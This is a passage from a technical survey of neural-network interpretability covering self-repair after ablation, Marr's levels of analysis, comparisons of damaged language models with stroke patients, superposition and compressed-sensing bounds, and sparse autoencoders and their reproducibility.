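To measure it, they compare two numbers. A language model gives every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, a score called a logit. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the model computes the logits from the final total. A component's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to a token's logit. If nothing downstream reacted, ablating the component would change the logit by exactly the change in its direct effect. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the difference:

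self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect)

Suppose a component's direct effect is 0.5 and ablation removes all of it, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues measured how later layers compensate when an earlier one is disrupted. In a model with 7 billion parameters, they resampled the output of one attention layer at a time (these layers move information between positions in the text), using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person played. For the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Part of this came from another attention layer increasing its own contribution. They named this increase the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. An earlier study had suggested that models learn such backups because some training methods randomly switch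 units off, but this model was not trained that way.

The rest came from late layers that normally lower the leading token's score and lowered it less after the ablation. This can look like repair even though no other component takes over the lost function. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one cancels 0.7 of it, their net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the first leaves the second with nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and the formula counts the other 0.7 as self-repair.

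Rushing and Nanda then ablated single attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, and used ordinary text instead of one set of factual prompts. They found self-repair in several families of models. It was usually incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original loss. Some of it came from a routine scaling step. Before computing the logits, a model divides the running total by a measure of its size, S. Removing a head often shrinks the total, to S′, so dividing by the smaller number enlarges everything that remains:

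Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δ(direct effect)

With a logit of 10, a lost direct effect of 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2 per cent change in scale offsets 0.19 of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that scaling offset about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as only roughly indicative. Zero ablation can distort the scale most, and zero-ablating one head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing positively to it. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the scaling factor fixed.

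Layers also partly cancel each other's outputs without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that adjacent layers add to the running total. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families the average was about −0.2, which means that the second vector cancels about a fifth of the first if the two have equal length. The pattern was absent early in training and strengthened later. This cancelling could account for some apparent self-repair, because ablating a layer leaves the next one with less to cancel. It cannot account for all of it, because researchers first reported backup heads in GPT-2, which lacks the pattern.

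A small effect after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues raise this concern about the deletion experiments of Morcos and colleagues, since a network may compensate best for its important components. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about the search for circuits, which only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components matter far more than the rest, so incomplete repair should seldom hide them, though it could still lead researchers to misclassify borderline cases.

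### Marr's three levels

The lesion results from the chip were accurate, but it would be a mistake to infer directly from damage to one part how a whole behaviour is produced. In 1976 David Marr and Tomaso Poggio set out a framework, now usually called Marr's levels, that separates three questions about any information-processing system. The adder can illustrate them.

| Level | Question | The adder |
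|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why? | The sum of two numbers, which a program needs |
| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | Binary digits, added column by column with carries |
| Implementation | What physical parts carry out the steps? | Transistors wired into logic gates |

An answer at one level does not determine the answers at the others. A machine could compute the same sum by counting up one at a time instead, and a person could follow the same column method with a pencil. The "Donkey Kong transistor" label links a physical part directly to a behaviour and skips the algorithm, where the transistor's actual function, the carry, would appear. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them.

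Vilas et al. propose organising interpretability research by Marr's levels, so that findings at one level guide research at the others. In their example from neuroscience, researchers had long known which brain circuits speech processing depends on, but understood what each structure contributes only after theorists proposed the steps of the computation. Their example from neural networks is a study that located factual information in the middle layers of a GPT model but found that this did not guarantee successful edits to the facts there. Vilas et al. suggest that researchers may have misjudged the layers' role because nobody had spelled out how the model produces its answer. He et al., who also compared mixed selectivity in brains and networks, sort the tools of both fields by Marr's levels because they think each level needs its own tools.

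Levels of analysis help to show what an explanation leaves out, but they do not show whether its proposed algorithm is correct. Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched a tiny network and found that two different algorithms passed the same causal test.

### Comparing damaged models with stroke patients

In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) look for an independent standard in human brain damage. They used a database of 410 people with lasting language problems after a stroke, but missing data reduced the samples to 214 for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion. Their method had three steps.

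1. From the patients' mix of errors, such as "goat" for sheep or the non-word "sheeb", they predicted how much damage each patient had in 24 brain regions.
2. They gave the same tests to a model with 13 billion parameters after adding random noise to the weights of one layer at a time, and classified its errors in the same way.
3. They fed the model's mix of errors into the prediction from step 1, which produced an imaginary brain lesion. They then compared this with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar, and with averages for random groups of five.

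The imaginary lesion matched the similar patients better than the random ones in 67.1 per cent of the naming conditions and 68.3 per cent of the completion conditions, compared with about half expected by chance. On average, though, the correlation rose by only 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for completion. The prediction was also limited because errors in naming explained at most 26 per cent of the variation in damage to any region.

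Fridriksson and colleagues present this as external validation for interpretability, but the comparison uses almost no information about the model's interior. Step 3 uses the mix of errors and ignores which layer received the noise, so a made-up list of errors in the same proportions would produce the same imaginary lesion and the same match. The match does support the method of predicting lesions from errors, which the researchers had already tested on patients, and the claim that a damaged model can make errors in roughly human proportions.

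The researchers acknowledge a similar problem with a related result, in which errors of meaning and errors of sound pointed to different brain pathways. The model may have inherited this division from the patient data used in step 1. They also say that matching behaviour leaves open whether the internal organisation matches. (Two of them have ownership interests in companies that hold patents on the approach.)

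The findings on individual layers are more relevant to interpretability. Errors of meaning were most common when noise was added to roughly layers 8 to 20 of the model's 40. Errors of sound were much rarer than in patients, perhaps because the model works with words and word pieces rather than assembling sounds. Fridriksson and colleagues propose a better test that starts from each patient's errors and finds which layers must be damaged to reproduce them. If patients with different deficits consistently matched different layers, that would be evidence about how the model is organised.

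### From observation to mechanism

Hu and colleagues drew principles from the experience of both fields. They number the principles from zero because the first applies to all the others. The chip provides an example of each.

| Principle | Applied to the chip |
|---|---|
| 0. Every inference depends on how researchers measure | Drawing the first frame is only one possible test of a game |
| 1. The unit of explanation is a hypothesis | The right unit might be a transistor, a gate or an adder |
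| 2. Information can be present without being used | A transistor can track pixel brightness without helping to set it |
| 3. Having an effect is different from having a known role | Damage stops Donkey Kong, but the transistor's role is to compute a carry |
| 4. Knowing the roles is different from knowing how they fit together | The carry from each column feeds into the next |
| 5. Researchers should look for what stays constant, then reconsider the unit | The account of carrying should hold for other games, and perhaps for chips with different wiring |

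Researchers need not follow the principles in order, and one study may address only a few of them. Hu and colleagues support the principles with past cases, but do not test whether they lead to more accurate explanations or specify how much evidence each step needs.

Their example for the fourth principle is an experiment on mice by Nuo Li and colleagues. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has planned, a motor area in each half of the brain carries activity that predicts the movement. Each half might maintain the plan alone, the two might hold duplicate copies, or each might depend on the other. When the researchers briefly silenced the area in one half, its activity was disturbed but recovered quickly. When they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. They concluded that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

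McGrath and colleagues left a similar question open for language models. When a later attention layer compensates for an ablated one, it may replace only the lost contribution to the logit, or also replace information that other layers need. They suggested ablating several components together to find out.

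## Compressed sensing: how many features fit in a layer

Neural network researchers learned from neuroscience to read many neurons together. They turned to compressed sensing to calculate how many features a layer can hold. It may explain why a layer with a few thousand units seems to represent far more concepts than it has units.

### Recovering a sparse signal

Suppose a signal z is a list of m numbers, of which at most k are not zero. An engineer cannot observe z directly and has only d measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries of z, with d much smaller than m:

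x = Az

The matrix A has d rows and m columns. Column aᵢ is the direction in which entry i changes the measurement. Because there are fewer equations than unknowns, infinitely many signals would produce the same x. The engineer can prefer one of them because the true signal is known to be sparse, meaning that few of its entries are nonzero.

Take three entries and two measurements, with a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.6, 0.8). All of these signals produce the measurement x = (0.6, 0.8):

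| Signal z | Nonzero entries | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) | 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Searching for the signal with the fewest nonzero entries takes far too long when m is large. Minimising the sum of squares is easy, but it gives (0.3, 0.4, 0.5), which spreads the signal over every entry. Minimising the sum of absolute values, known as ℓ1 minimisation, is also manageable and gives the sparse signal (0, 0, 1).

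With this matrix, ℓ1 minimisation recovers any signal that has one nonzero entry, but it can fail with two. If the true signal was (0.6, 0.8, 0), ℓ1 minimisation still returns (0, 0, 1), because a₃ is a combination of a₁ and a₂. Recovering less sparse signals requires columns that are closer to orthogonal, so that no two small groups of columns can be combined to give the same vector. Only d directions can be exactly orthogonal in d dimensions, but the number that can be nearly orthogonal grows exponentially with d, and directions drawn at random usually are nearly orthogonal.

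Wide angles between pairs of columns are not always enough to recover the signal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. They are spread as widely as possible, but they add up to zero, so the signals (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) produce the same measurement and no method can tell them apart. The classical proofs therefore rely on a stronger condition, restricted isometry, which requires A to roughly preserve the length of every sparse signal.

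David Donoho, Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao and Justin Romberg established the main results in 2006. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) state them as a single theorem in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. For signals of length m, there is a matrix A with d rows, where d is k log(m/k) up to a constant factor, for which ℓ1 minimisation exactly recovers every signal with at most k nonzero entries. For a signal with a million entries, 10 of them nonzero, k log(m/k) is about 115 using natural logarithms, and doubling the signal's length adds only about 7.

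### Toy Models of Superposition

In a neural network, z lists how strongly each feature is present in an input, x is a layer's activation vector, and each column of A is a feature's direction. Under the superposition hypothesis, features outnumber dimensions, so their directions cannot all be orthogonal. A reading of one feature therefore includes a little of the others, which researchers call interference. If features are sparse, they seldom interfere, and storing more of them may be worth the errors.

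Nobody knows the true features of a large network, so Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. They assumed that features are sparse, that they outnumber the dimensions and that some matter more than others. Each feature was 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the features through a narrow layer, h = Wz, and restore them with the same matrix:

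ẑ = ReLU(WᵀWz + b)

(The paper writes x for the list of features.) ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b holds one constant per feature. Training minimised a weighted squared error, in which Iᵢ is the importance of feature i:

loss = Σ Iᵢ (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)², summed over features and inputs

One experiment used n = 20 features and m = 5 dimensions, with importance Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ, so the first feature mattered nearly 900 times as much as the last. Without the ReLU, the network always gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active. As features grew sparser, it began to store extra ones in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, starting with the less important features. When features were very sparse, all the features it stored, including the most important, had overlapping directions.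 A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

Shi and colleagues use a simple case to show why opposite pairs are useful. Two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share one number, h = z₁ − z₂. The network estimates the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both estimates are correct unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and both estimates are 0. The expected squared error is therefore 2p². Storing only the first feature and always guessing 0 for the second gives an error of p, so sharing is better when p is below one half. If each feature appears in 5 per cent of inputs, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without.

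The ReLU matters as much as the sparsity. Without it, even the best linear readout of h explains only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

The directions also formed other arrangements, such as a pentagon when five features, each absent 90 per cent of the time, shared two dimensions. In a regular pentagon with directions of length 1, a lone feature of size 1 gives a reading of 1 on its own direction, 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings without changing the correct one. A negative constant b can remove the 0.31s, but it also lowers the correct reading, and the network partly compensates with longer directions.

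Elhage and colleagues also found sharp transitions between dropping a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it a dimension of its own. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the core results, so superposition in these small networks is well established. The Redwood researchers found quite different transitions with other activation functions, which is a reason for caution about the details.

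### What carried over from compressed sensing

*Toy Models of Superposition* took from compressed sensing a reason to think superposition possible, and also a limit on it. In various settings, no method can recover a k-sparse signal from fewer than about k log(m/k) measurements, and a single network layer is a much weaker decoder than the algorithms engineers use. If each of m features is active with probability p, about pm are active at once, and the limit becomes

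d of order m × p × log(1/p)

With constants omitted, this allows about 22 features per dimension when p is 1 per cent and about 145 when p is 0.1 per cent. So at a fixed level of sparsity, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the layer's width. The classical bound allows exponential growth only if k stays fixed as m grows. Elhage and colleagues say that applying the bound to their model is not entirely straightforward, partly because the model may not represent unimportant features at all.

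*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a later study of a large language model, describes superposition as "arguably just taking these ideas seriously in the context of neural representations". This leaves out an important difference in how the signal is recovered. An engineer can choose A to make recovery possible and solve a new optimisation problem for every measurement, whereas a network learns its directions by training, and the next layer has to read them with one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity.

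Elhage and colleagues were more cautious about real networks, writing that it was "very unclear what to generalize" from their small ones. They noted that real networks contain polysemantic neurons, and that in the image classifier InceptionV1 these become more common in later layers, where features are probably rarer. These observations are consistent with superposition but don't establish it, because neurons can be polysemantic without it. For example, if two orthogonal feature directions that each align with a neuron are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features are still orthogonal. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Victor Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though the layer had room for every feature, because the random starting weights happened to put several features on one neuron. Elhage and colleagues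 left open how to test statistically for superposition, how many features a real model stores, and whether superposition would disappear in larger models.

### Stored linearly, read linearly

Elhage and colleagues also argued that if a layer stores features as directions, the next layer can easily read them. Garg and colleagues treat storing and reading as separate properties. Features are linearly represented if the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, x = Az. They are linearly accessible if each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ whose product with the activations, bᵢ·x, is within a small error ε of the feature's value zᵢ.

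In their example, a two-dimensional layer stores "cat" and "happy" in directions that are only 60 degrees apart:

| Feature | Stored along a | Read with b |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1/2, √3/2) | (0, 2/√3) |
| happy | (1, 0) | (1, −1/√3) |

Suppose a text is fully about a cat and half happy, so z is 1 for cat and 0.5 for happy. The activations are then (0.5, 0.87) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (1, 0.87). Reading each feature along the direction that stores it gives 1.25 for cat and 1 for happy, both too high. The probe vectors give the correct values, 0.87 × 2/√3 = 1 for cat and 1 − 0.87/√3 = 0.5 for happy, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. The best direction for reading a feature can therefore differ from the direction a researcher would add to the activations to induce it.

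This solution fails when a third feature is added to the plane. Unless two of the stored directions lie on the same line, no probe in the plane can be perpendicular to both of the others, so some interference remains. The number of dimensions needed then depends on how much interference can accumulate. If each of k active features adds at most μ to another feature's reading, the total is at most kμ, so guaranteeing an error below ε requires μ to be at most about ε/k. Fitting m directions with overlaps that small requires d to be of order (log m)/μ², which is k² log m for a fixed ε.

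Garg and colleagues also prove that no choice of A and the probes can do much better. The overlaps between all m probes and all m feature directions form a table with 1s, or nearly 1s, on its diagonal. The table has rank at most d, and if its rank is low, it must have large entries off the diagonal. They show that some probe then overlaps heavily with at least 2k other features, and that at least k of those push its reading in the same direction. An input containing k features that push in the same direction makes the reading wrong. Linear reading therefore needs d of order at least (k²/log k) log(m/k).

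For a million features, the formulas give these values, with natural logarithms and constants omitted:

| Active features k | ℓ1 recovery suffices: k log(m/k) | Linear reading needs: (k²/log k) log(m/k) | Linear reading suffices: k² log m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,382 |
| 20 | 216 | 1,445 | 5,526 |

Doubling the number of active features nearly doubles the first figure and quadruples the last. The total number of features matters much less, and for a fixed k it can grow exponentially with the width of the layer under both kinds of reading. These figures leave out constants, so none of them is a usable estimate of a model's width. With the constants included, the simple argument for linear reading requires just over 22,000 dimensions to keep every error below 0.5 with 10 active features.

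Garg and colleagues prove that adding a constant and a ReLU to each probe does not significantly reduce the requirement. Their bounds apply when every combination of up to k features must be read correctly. The opposite pair is consistent with this result because a ReLU reads it almost perfectly only on average, and fails whenever both features are present.

That requirement may be stricter than a network needs. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) fixes one set of active features and draws the directions at random. Some interference is positive and some negative, so most of it cancels, and d of order k log m is enough with high probability. By Vompa's formula, 10 active features out of a million need about 1,500 dimensions to keep every error below 0.5 with 99 per cent probability, if there is no other noise.

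This brings the number of dimensions needed for linear reading close to the classical bound again, but only for typical inputs. Vompa's numerical tests also used randomly generated directions, so they support the mathematics but don't show that trained networks behave this way. Training may place features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", in similar directions, so that each makes the other easier to read. Rarer combinations, such as Christmas in July, would not benefit, and a guarantee for typical inputs may not cover them.

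A linear probe can fail to find a feature that the layer stores. When two features are stored in opposite directions, a linear probe never explains more than half the variance, while a ReLU reading becomes nearly perfect as the features become rare. Vompa argues that standard sparse autoencoders share the limits of linear reading. Vompa also argues that a language model might use features that these autoencoders cannot recover, because it can refine a reading over several layers.

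### Computing in superposition

A network has to compute with its features as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each of 100 inputs using 40 neurons. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each input needs two neurons, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 inputs without sharing. Each neuron handled one input when inputs were usually nonzero, but several when inputs were very sparse. In the sparse case, the network approximated the absolute values of more inputs than it had neurons. However, only the middle layer had to share neurons, because each input and output had its own dimension.

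*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies the harder task of detecting every pair of features that occur together. Unit B in the cat-and-car network, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), does this for one pair. With one such unit per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 units.

Their construction shares units between pairs:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, and set its constant so that it responds only when at least two of them are active.
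2. To check for a cat and a car together, average the neurons whose subsets contain both.
3. If both are present, all of these neurons respond. If the input contains a cat and a boat instead, only the few whose subsets also contain "boat" respond, so the average stays near 0.

The number of neurons required grows only as a power of log m, or roughly as √m if the inputs are themselves in superposition. These results describe very large m. The proof for separate inputs uses a factor of log⁸ m, which for 1,000 features is about 5 million, ten times the number of pairs. For a million features it is about 1.3 billion, compared with 500 billion pairs, so there is a saving only at around that scale.

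Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights represents all these pairs. A linear probe could therefore find "cat and car" in a network that had never learned to compute it and never used it. This gives a mathematical reason why information can be decodable without being used, as neuroscientists and probing researchers found by experiment.

Interference also accumulates from layer to layer. To control it, Hänni and colleagues alternate the computing layers with layers that clean up small errors, which lets a deep network of width d imitate a sparse logic circuit of width about d^1.5. They cite weak evidence for such cleaning in GPT-2, whose outputs barely change when researchers alter its activations slightly. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts the d^1.5 result with a construction that applies a threshold after every stage and reaches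 nearly d².

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) introduces that construction and also proves an upper limit on how many outputs a layer can compute. Two connected layers of n neurons each have about n² weights between them, which can encode about n² bits if each weight holds a fixed number of bits. Specifying m′ outputs, each an arbitrary choice of which features to combine, takes about m′ log m′ bits, so n must be at least of order √(m′ log m′). With constants omitted, 1,000 neurons can compute at most about 88,000 such outputs, although they could store exponentially many features. The random-subset construction does not contradict this limit, because it always computes an output for every pair of features, so the weights don't have to specify which pairs to combine.

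We therefore learn little about how many operations a layer performs by counting the directions it stores. Hänni and colleagues suggest that researchers who extract features from language models look for a number of features closer to the square of a layer's width.

### Assumptions about the features

All of these results assume that only a few features are active at once. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in a trained network are sparse. Some properties, such as how formal a text is, have a value for almost every input. If a layer stores many such properties, they interfere with one another constantly, and the bounds for sparse signals do not apply.

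The results also assume that each feature has one direction and that activations are sums of those directions. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that, in language models, some quantities vary along curves and some concepts occupy several dimensions. This evidence is not conclusive because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. Researchers can often keep the assumptions by redefining the features, so the assumptions are hard to refute.

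Both assumptions rest on a third, that there is a fixed list of true features to count. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and used the last, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this is slightly circular, and nobody can train the larger network to check. Even in their small networks, the list could not always be recovered. When two features always appeared together and the network had too little space for both, it stored their combination as one direction and dropped the difference between them. A researcher who didn't know how the data was generated would have counted the two features as one.

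In compressed sensing, the engineer knows A and only has to find z. Researchers studying a trained network have only the activations x, so they must estimate the directions and the feature values together, with no list of the true features to check them against.

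## Sparse coding: recovering features with learned dictionaries

Dictionary learning is the engineering term for searching for directions and feature values together. The set of directions is the dictionary, and the list z of feature values for one input is that input's code. Compressed sensing's guarantees do not cover this task because they assume A is known.

Some of the resulting ambiguity is harmless. If a direction doubles in length while its entries in z halve, the product Az stays the same, and the order of the directions doesn't matter either. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious case. Suppose a network has one direction for each of three colours and three shapes, and every input is a single coloured shape. A dictionary of those six directions describes each input with two of them. A dictionary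 of nine directions, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one per input. Both reproduce the activations exactly, but the sparser dictionary doesn't match the network.

### From photographs to language models

Dictionary learning reached neural networks by way of neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed sparse coding as an account of the visual cortex. They took small patches x of natural photographs and looked for a dictionary D and codes z that minimise

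Σ ( ‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ| )

where the outer sum runs over patches. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, the second penalises codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the balance between them. The usual procedure alternates between two steps: hold D fixed and find the best code for each patch, then hold the codes fixed and improve D. The directions that Olshausen and Field obtained resembled the bars of light that excite the cells Hubel and Wiesel had recorded, although nothing in the objective mentions edges.

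In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) trace how similar methods spread to language. Researchers first applied them to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise the contexts in which a word occurs. They used the word intrusion test to measure whether a dimension of these vectors had a clear meaning. In this test, people see a list such as "violin, cello, tractor, flute", in which all but one of the words score high on the dimension, and try to pick out the intruder.

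In 2012 Brian Murphy and colleagues achieved 92.33 per cent precision on this test with sparse codes, compared with 46.33 per cent with a standard compression method. The sparse codes were easier to read but no better at predicting people's behaviour or brain scans. In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and colleagues made other word vectors sparse, and accuracy rose from 57 to 71 per cent.

In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to all the layers of BERT together. BERT is a language model in which a word's vector depends on the sentence around it. The team found that word meanings separated more clearly in later layers, and that some directions responded to repeated patterns in the text. Their evidence was mostly qualitative, and in this respect weaker than the word intrusion tests.

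The superposition hypothesis describes activations as sums of a few directions from a large set. Sparse coding assumes the same structure, so the hypothesis gave researchers a new reason to use it. In 2023 two groups, one led by Hoagy Cunningham and the other by Trenton Bricken, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to extract readable features from language models. By 2024 OpenAI researchers had trained an SAE with 16 million directions on activations from GPT-4.

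### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network with one wide layer. The units of that layer, called latents, outnumber the dimensions of the activation vector x. An encoder computes the code, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from it:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of D is one latent's direction, and b and c are constants. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average of

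loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

This is the sparse coding objective again, without the absolute values because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Researchers keep each column of D at length 1 because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by lengthening the columns and shrinking the codes.

For example, suppose an SAE has learned the three directions used earlier to illustrate compressed sensing, a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Each latent computes zᵢ = ReLU(5aᵢ·x − 4). With c = 0 and λ = 0.1, the results are:

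| Feature present | x | Code z | Reconstruction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first, size 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.1 |
| third, size 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.1 |
| third, size 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.25 |

In the second row, the products aᵢ·x are 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Multiplying by 5 and subtracting 4 gives −1, 0 and 1, so the constant turns off the two latents whose directions only overlap with the third. In the last row, it also turns off the correct latent.

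The penalty also shrinks the code. For a lone feature of size s, the code that minimizes the loss is s − λ/2, which here is 0.95 instead of 1. TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries in each code.

### The amortisation gap

Sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every input, whereas an SAE computes each code in a single pass through its encoder. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the work of training the encoder is spread over all later inputs. This approach lets researchers process billions of activations, but the codes may be worse than the optimal ones, a difference called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for each activation.

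In the example, no encoder weights make the third feature's latent correct for all three features. To match the third feature's size, whatever that size is, the latent needs a constant of 0 and weights w with w·a₃ = 1. To be zero for the other two features, it needs w·a₁ and w·a₂ to be zero or negative. But a₃ = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂, so w·a₃ would then be zero or negative too. ℓ1 minimisation avoids this problem because it solves a separate optimisation for each input.

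O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved more generally that an encoder with one linear step and one nonlinearity must get some codes wrong when features outnumber dimensions, two or more features can be active at once, and compressed sensing could recover every code. They also compared sparse coding with an SAE on artificial data with 16 features, 3 active at a time, in 8 dimensions. When each method had to learn both the directions and the codes, the codes from sparse coding matched the true ones over 10 per cent better.

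O'Neill and colleagues compared how well a language model could label 500 GPT-2 features from each method. One copy of the model wrote a description of a feature, and another used the description to predict which new examples would activate it. The median score was 0.83 for an encoder with an extra layer and about 0.6 for both the SAE and iterative sparse coding, though they suspect they had not trained the sparse coding well. This counts against the idea that simple encoders give more readable features. Bricken and colleagues, however, preferred simple encoders because a powerful one might extract features that the model being studied does not use. A readability score cannot address this concern, which also applies to powerful probes.

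### Reconstruction, sparsity and readable labels

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its reconstruction error, the number of latents active per input, and how well people or language models can label the latents. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. The largest had 128 times as many latents as the smallest and cut the squared error from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number active per input rose only from 35 to 44. The largest SAE therefore compresses better, but an SAE can do well on all three measures even if its latents aren't the network's own features.

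Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example in which an SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly but recovers the wrong feature values. The true features have values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension, so the activation vector is (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2). An SAE that has learned all three directions correctly returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). This code is sparser than the true feature values, but it makes the second feature, which is actually the strongest, look weaker than the first, and it sets the third to zero.

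The sparsity penalty can be lower for the wrong dictionary. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the penalty for a blue square is 1 + 1 = 2 with the six-direction dictionary and √2, or about 1.41, with the nine-direction one. An easily understood label such as "blue square" would not reveal the mistake, and researchers have obtained convincing labels even from SAEs trained on networks with random weights.

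### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE finds a network's own features, training it again should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, with only the random seed for the initial weights differing. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is generous, since it allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, but random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

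In Pythia, a model with 160 million parameters, 42 per cent of about 33,000 latents were shared between runs. In Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, 30 per cent of 131,000 were shared. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of one run's latents had no match in any of the others.

The unmatched latents had lower label scores on average, but many were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. The latent's closest available counterpart in another run had a similarity of 0.10. Each run therefore misses some features that a researcher would have accepted if that run had found them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

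Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on a layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and compared decoder directions using the same threshold of 0.7. On average a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, much more often than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, which used different models and parts of the network. Reappearance also depended on the type of SAE:

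| Type | Active latents | Variance explained | In at least 95% of other runs | In at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

A JumpReLU latent outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold learned in training. In this comparison, the most repeatable type of SAE reconstructed the activations least well. With longer training, the share of unstable latents in TopK SAEs fell, then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

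Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active. This still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing the stable ones. The unstable latents tended to respond to capital letters, punctuation and fragments of words.

Individual unstable directions seldom reappeared, but the space they spanned was similar from run to run. To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features each had their own direction, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same points in a plane.

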